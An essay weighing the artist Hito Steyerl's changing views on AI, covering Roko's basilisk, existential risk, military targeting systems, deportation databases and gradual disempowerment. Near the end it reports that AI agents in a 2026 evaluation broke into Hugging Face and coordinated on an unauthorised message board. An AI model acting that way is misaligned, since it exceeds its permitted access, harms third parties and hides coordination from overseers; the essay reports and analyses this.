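Steyerl's opinion of the technology has risen quickly. In 2023 she told Brown that most of the renderings "look quite crappy". In a text on her film *This is the Future*, Eyebeam reported that she preferred the term "artificial stupidity" to "artificial intelligence". She uses it for crude, malfunctioning automation that still reorganises society. In September 2024 she called the new models "very coarse instruments" and said their output looked no better than an ordinary video image. By July 2025 she thought a book written by a language model would need considerable fixing, "but probably not for very much longer".

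When Ramos asked whether "artificial stupidity" was still the right description, Steyerl answered, "Not anymore." She said language models "are now very competent and can fully write on my behalf".

Her view has changed less than it seems. Her harsh judgements of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about image generators, and by "coarse" she meant hard to control. She praises language models, and hasn't said that the pictures have become good. Still, she gave up a phrase that people associate with her.

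Her reviewers were more attached to the old view. Nguyen writes that Steyerl challenges readers to realise AI's "artificial stupidity". Apollo's reviewer, Tim Smith-Laing, found it hard to imagine ChatGPT imitating her with any success, though Steyerl now seems to find that plausible.

### Which criticisms survive better AI?

Some of Steyerl's criticisms depended on AI products being weak. Smith-Laing quotes her as saying that the AI industry falls back on weapons "in the absence of a killer app". OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so the industry does have an application that people want, even if it also sells to armies.

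Steyerl claims that statistical image-making cannot capture "something which is not yet already known". As a general claim about AI, this is false. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, published in December 2023 by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a counterexample called FunSearch. In this system, a language model writes short programs, another program runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as material for the next attempt. FunSearch found a cap set, a collection of grid points with no three in a line, that was larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

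Bauman asked Steyerl about the machine learning researcher Phillip Isola's hypothesis that different neural networks develop similar internal representations because they all model the same world. She guessed that they converge because they all train on the same "internet wreckage" and reproduce its patterns. Her explanation doesn't rule out Isola's, because much of that wreckage consists of photographs and descriptions of the same world.

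Steyerl trained as a documentary filmmaker, however, and she may have meant "capturing" more narrowly. A computer can check a cap set without any observation of the world. A camera in a street can record something nobody knew, but even a very good generator can't show what happened there without a record of it. In this sense her claim holds, and it matters more as generated pictures become more convincing.

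Steyerl also grants that machine learning is useful. She told Shimon that it already helps with simulation and pattern recognition and that people are finding convincing new uses for it. She told Bauman that its potential in fields like medicine and physics seems "vastly underutilized". Here she objects to what the technology's owners choose to do with it, so better models would not resolve her complaint.

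The onboarding argument becomes stronger as AI improves, because customers will find a useful service harder to cancel. In 2023 Steyerl expected people to pay for services "which you actually really don't need". But if Copilot writes a decent report, the customer gets something for the extra £25 and has less reason to feel cheated.

Steyerl's recent writing on images relies less on how they look. In 2009 she could tell an image's status from its resolution, but now she asks "how much power is the image backed by?", whether the rendering is beautiful or crappy. Power here means the energy needed to render, store and retrieve the image, along with whatever makes it more visible than other images.

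Hype about investment doesn't depend on AI being weak either, because an announced data centre might never be built however good AI is. Steyerl has been studying Topusko in Croatia, where American investors and local developers have announced a $50 billion data centre. She told Somaini that she analyses such announcements as performance art, in which politicians pretend to have a say in what Western capital plans. She raises the possibility that this one will turn out to be a "pump and dump", a scheme in which promoters talk up an investment and then sell their holdings.

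Two of the reviewers wanted more from *Medium Hot* on how to address ownership. Harrison finds the book urgent but also "a maddening attempt to check all the boxes", and would have liked an overt call to action. Nguyen considers the analysis persuasive but finds few remedies beyond support for strikes and collective organising. Smith-Laing, who calls the book "a brilliant salvo", doesn't seem to need a programme from it. Harrison and Nguyen have a point about the book. Their criticism applies less to what Steyerl has done since, with Lossy and her support for public models, although neither would help a customer who wants Word without Copilot.

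## Existential risk and the harms Steyerl puts first

One essay in Steyerl's *Medium Hot* does end with something like the call to action that Harrison found missing. It is about Roko's basilisk, and the magazine Elephant published it as an excerpt. Steyerl wrote it as a slide lecture that goes wrong. She says she can't show a basilisk because somebody has replaced all her pictures of one with photographs of people spelling *hayır*, Turkish for "no", with their bodies. They were protesting against the 2017 referendum in which President Erdoğan asked for much wider powers. At the end she admits that she swapped the slides herself.

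She describes the basilisk as a bet about whether to support building a superintelligent AI. People are free to refuse, but they know that the AI will arrive anyway and come back from the future to torture its former enemies forever. She identifies the basilisk with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can match people at nearly any intellectual work. Hobbes named the sovereign state after a monster, the Leviathan, so she asks what kind of state the basilisk stands for. She answers that it stands for a state that automates decisions and tells people they have no alternative, as she thinks neoliberal governments have done for decades. She concludes that anyone who is told this should say no.

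The essay also draws a historical comparison between Biosphere 2 and LessWrong, the forum where the basilisk appeared in 2010. Between 1991 and 1994, crews lived sealed inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse in Arizona, to test whether people could survive in a space colony, and they barely managed. Steyerl writes that the experiment apparently inspired *Big Brother*, and that autocratic politicians later borrowed reality television's habit of making a show of elimination. She thinks LessWrong had a similar unintended effect on politics and may have been an "involuntary incubator" for the ideas of the alt-right, particularly neoreaction, a movement that would replace democracy with monarchs or chief executives.

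She also calls the basilisk the ancestor of longtermist fears about extinction. Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is among our most important moral tasks, because far more people may live then than now. Steyerl blames it for putting a future "existential risk" ahead of the harm AI already does to people.

### What Roko proposed

The original thought experiment involves no time travel. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, an account from a sister site of LessWrong and so not a neutral one, quotes the post by a user called Roko. His reasoning went roughly like this:

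1. A benevolent future AI would want people to have built it as early and as safely as possible.
2. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do.
3. Suppose they predict that it will punish everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. They then have a reason to give more.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes.

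The obvious objection is that once the AI exists, people have already donated or not, so torturing them would waste resources. Roko tried to answer this with a decision theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. Suppose two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under standard decision theory, you should defect whatever the other player does. But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same move, so you will each get either $10 or $1, and cooperating looks better. Roko thought that a person who predicts the AI accurately enough is linked to it in a similar way.

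Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth knows enough about a future AI to be in that position. He added that an AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never followed through. He still deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made the idea famous.

Bensinger (2015) adds in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that most users rejected the argument and that Roko meant it as a reason never to build such an AI. When someone objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko said he was on the mob's side.

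So Steyerl's "no" was also Roko's conclusion. The time travel is a harmless mistake, since she uses it mostly for a joke about red hackers who send messages from a better future. Her claim that the AI will arrive anyway is more of a problem, because an AI that was certain to arrive would gain nothing from threatening people. Roko's AI makes threats because people's money could affect the outcome. His story is about blackmail, which fits what she says about bullying but fits much less well with a politics in which nobody's choice matters.

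### Where the history goes wrong

Steyerl calls Yudkowsky the founder of RationalWiki, which she describes as a "post-humanist community forum". According to The Seattle Times' *Conservapedia* (2007), Peter Lipson, a Michigan doctor, and several other editors started RationalWiki after administrators blocked them from Conservapedia, a conservative Christian encyclopedia. RationalWiki is a sceptics' wiki that has often criticised LessWrong and did much to spread the basilisk story.

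The mix-up matters because she quotes RationalWiki on the origins of neoreaction, and a reader will take the quotation as an admission from inside Yudkowsky's circle when it comes from a hostile outsider. The quotation also traces the movement to Bay Area "technolibertarian" culture in general, not to LessWrong. Curtis Yarvin, the movement's best-known writer, started his blog in 2007, two years before LessWrong existed, and only 28 of 3,060 respondents to the forum's 2016 survey called themselves neoreactionary. Steyerl grants that Yudkowsky "believably" distanced himself from neoreactionaries. Some of them did take part in discussions on LessWrong, but this evidence is not enough to justify the word "incubator".

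The fear of extinction is older than the basilisk, so Steyerl has the order backwards when she suggests that the basilisk frightened Yudkowsky into his views. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined the term and listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways the world might end. In his example, an AI asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Business Insider reports that Yudkowsky has worked on AGI since 2001. Roko took existential risk for granted in his post, since his AI punishes people who already knew about the risk.

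Steyerl is fairer about the airstrikes. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an international ban on large training runs and for governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". She mentions the ban, which many people who quote the airstrike line leave out. If anything, she understates the proposal, since he had in mind strikes on a country that had never joined the agreement, and he thought a shooting war less frightening than a violation of the ban.

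Steyerl is partly right about Bostrom and fertility. Under the heading "'Dysgenic' pressures", he wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places. But he didn't propose to correct this. He pointed out that IQ scores had been rising, and he expected other developments to make the issue irrelevant long before evolution could have much effect. One of those developments was genetic engineering that lets parents choose traits such as intelligence, so her unease has some basis. A racist email about intelligence that he wrote in 1996 and apologised for in 2023 would have been stronger evidence for it.

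These errors ruin her account of where the fear came from, but they don't affect her complaint about priorities. Bostrom's paper supports that complaint better than anything she quotes. He lists the world wars, AIDS and Chernobyl, and says that for humankind as a whole even the worst such catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He adds that they were tragic for the people affected, but someone who thinks this way will probably not make a deportation database a top priority.

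### Weapons, databases and memes

Steyerl puts the military use of AI first among its harms. She told Yalcinkaya that AI is accelerating weapons development in Gaza, Ukraine and Turkey, and that Western arms makers use Ukraine as a lightly regulated place for research. Drones cost much less than fighter jets, and they rely on the automated visual recognition that surveillance states developed in the 2010s.

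She also named two Israeli systems, Lavender and Where's Daddy. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that Where's Daddy signalled when a target had entered the family home. The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases and that they sometimes spent 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers are right, a mediocre system, far short of AGI, did enormous harm because people acted on its output. That is the strongest support for what Steyerl used to call artificial stupidity.

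Her claim that Palantir, a data-analysis company, is "creating deportation databases" also has some basis in fact. In April 2025 the US immigration agency ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps the agency select people for deportation and track who has left the country. Steyerl says the data came from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office. Journalists reported that DOGE staff were pooling several agencies' records for immigration enforcement, but Palantir has denied building a master database on Americans.

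Steyerl gives an earlier example in which people could decline to hand over their data. *¿Formación del sentido común?* (Steyerl, 2024), the Spanish version of a New Left Review essay, examines Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that offered people free cryptocurrency for a scan of their irises. In a Berlin shopping centre, she watched two recruiters approach young men for half an hour without scanning anyone, while the men queued for free waffles at the next stand. People don't have the same chance to refuse when a government already holds their records.

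In March 2025 the White House posted an AI cartoon of a weeping woman in handcuffs to advertise her arrest by immigration officers. A month earlier, President Trump had shared an AI video of Gaza as a luxury resort. Steyerl calls the video "eliminationist", although one of its makers said he had meant it as satire. The difference lies in how much power backs the image, a question Steyerl herself raises, because a filmmaker's joke takes on another meaning when a president with influence over Gaza's future posts it.

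"Why is machine learning technology deployed to spread deportation memes and not cancer research?" she asked Bauman. It's deployed for both. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Her better point in the same interview is that a few owners control the data centres, chips and energy, so their opponents may be able to use AI tactically but not, for now, strategically. She told Shimon that "different types of authoritarians" own and control most of it, but that the situation will probably be completely different in 30, 50 or 200 years.

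### *Mechanical Kurds*

Her 13-minute video installation *Mechanical Kurds* (2025) is about the people who trained the machines. The title plays on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for microwork (small, badly paid tasks such as labelling pictures). During the pandemic, Steyerl learned that refugees in Middle Eastern camps were doing such work and that the World Bank was promoting it. Her producer took a long time to find Kurdish microworkers in northern Iraq, and then war interrupted filming. By the time the crew arrived, she told Somaini, the workers had lost these jobs because machines could now caption pictures.

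Steyerl expected to listen to the workers rather than to confirm a theory, and their account was milder than the usual one. She sums up their attitude as "Shit pay, but no other jobs" in a conversation with the artist Simon Denny, published in *CURA.* magazine (Denny and Steyerl, in *Simon Denny + Hito Steyerl*). One man had launched his own drone in a militarised mountain area, and the Turkish army jammed its GPS and took it.

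The film also includes a journalist who barely survived a Turkish drone strike. Steyerl says that the machine vision these workers helped to develop went into drones, among many other things, and that drones were shooting at people in the same region. Both claims are plausible, but she doesn't trace the workers' labels to a particular weapon. Labelled pictures of cars and people improve recognition software in general, and remote pilots fly Turkey's best-known armed drones, so a strike doesn't show that software chose the target. The film is strong evidence about how the workers lived and what they thought of the job, but weaker evidence that their labels were used in drones.

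### Denny's objection

Denny, a New Zealander who lives in Berlin, makes work about the technology industry and once accepted an invitation to talk with the investor Peter Thiel. He thinks that critics who call technologists fascists may miss what is new about them. In June 2025 he spoke at a conference in Munich subtitled "The new AI-thoritarians", and thought its premise settled the question in advance. He told Steyerl that anyone who diagnoses too early can end up "fighting a phantom". The charge is also easy to dismiss, since the investor Marc Andreessen can say that a journalist who calls him a fascist has missed the point. Denny would rather ask why Andreessen admires the Futurist poet Marinetti. He suspects that language that dignifies violence is useful to someone who funds a weapons company.

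Steyerl conceded part of this, saying that she isn't in the camp that "enthusiastically labels everything Fascism" and that Andreessen is "not Mussolini. Not even Musk-olini." But she argued that something like Fascism exists today in many mutations, and that people have to develop a vocabulary for it by trial and error.

That's a reasonable answer, though she had been less careful with Yalcinkaya, using the terms "techno-fascism" and "fascist slop". The word "fascist" adds little to her case. A wrongly deported person has the same complaint whatever we call the database's owner, and critics are harder to dismiss when they describe the database than when they label its owner.

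In the same conversation, Steyerl asked whether the talk of existential risk was over. Denny thought it had lost much of its force, and he was relieved because investors on podcasts had gone back to treating AI as a tool.

### The case for worrying about extinction

*The AI Ban We Need*, published in TIME in November 2025, warns that companies are spending billions to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. Yet "No one knows how to control AIs that are vastly more competent" than any human. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 TIME essay that here they would have to succeed on "the first really critical try", because nobody would survive to try again. He added that if AGI developers had to meet even the standards for a bridge that carries a few thousand cars, the whole field would shut down tomorrow.

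Worrying about existential risk doesn't require longtermism. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told The Spectator that, at a guess, a baby born now is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. Whether or not his estimate is sound, it concerns children who are already alive, so Steyerl's description of longtermism as a concern for offspring "a million years down the line" doesn't address it.

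In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts people from present harms. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, reported its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

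This is good evidence against the claim that the public can only fear one thing at a time. But Steyerl's claim is mainly about the priorities of a "right-wing tech elite". Survey respondents can worry about several things without giving anything up, so their answers can't show how ministers divide their limited time or foundations their limited money. That would require comparing grants, legislation and company budgets. Even if the comparison showed that attention to existential risk distracts from other harms, the risk would be no less real.

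So it also matters whether loss of control is still speculative. When Steyerl wrote the basilisk essay, AGI was "still unrealised" and the AI that worried her was dysfunctional. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In October, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that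 Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training.

AI agents have therefore already acted outside their developers' control in at least one documented case. Extinction remains a prediction, and METR's findings don't justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty that it will happen. However, the weakness of current models is reassuring only until they improve, and Steyerl herself now calls language models "very competent".

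### Where Steyerl and the doomsayers meet

Steyerl and those who warn of existential risk both fear an arms race. Steyerl told Bauman that AI is creating arms races and "massacres at scale", and she told Denny that AI companies are looking for "military Keynesianism", in which arms spending props up the economy. Denny warned that such spending can keep growing beyond anyone's control, and Steyerl agreed. Yudkowsky wants no exceptions for governments or militaries in his proposed ban on the largest training runs. The ban would still not prevent most of the harms Steyerl lists, because neither a deportation database nor the recognition software in a drone needs such a large training run.

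Bostrom's definition could also include Steyerl's main fear. It covers permanent damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction, and one of his scenarios is a lasting global regime run by the few people who control the first superintelligence. Rule by the oligarchs in *Medium Hot* would fit the definition if nobody could ever remove them.

The closest match is her remark to Yalcinkaya in 2025 that the Anthropocene, the age of human dominance over the planet, might be short because humans are working hard on "superseding themselves, by leaving control to systems like capitalism or AI". Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues had similarly argued that January, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that humanity could lose control without any AI revolt. In their view, economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers.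 As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and those that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. People who have lost economic power then find it harder to regain it through politics, until the loss becomes irreversible.

Steyerl described the same mechanism more briefly to Bauman. One traditional argument for democracy, she said, is that states should offer equal opportunities to find talent. If machines supply the talent, that argument disappears and "just plain Habsburgs" can rule. In her account, the rulers keep their power because they own the technology, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss for humanity as a whole, in which owners who delegate more and more decisions to AI could eventually lose control too.
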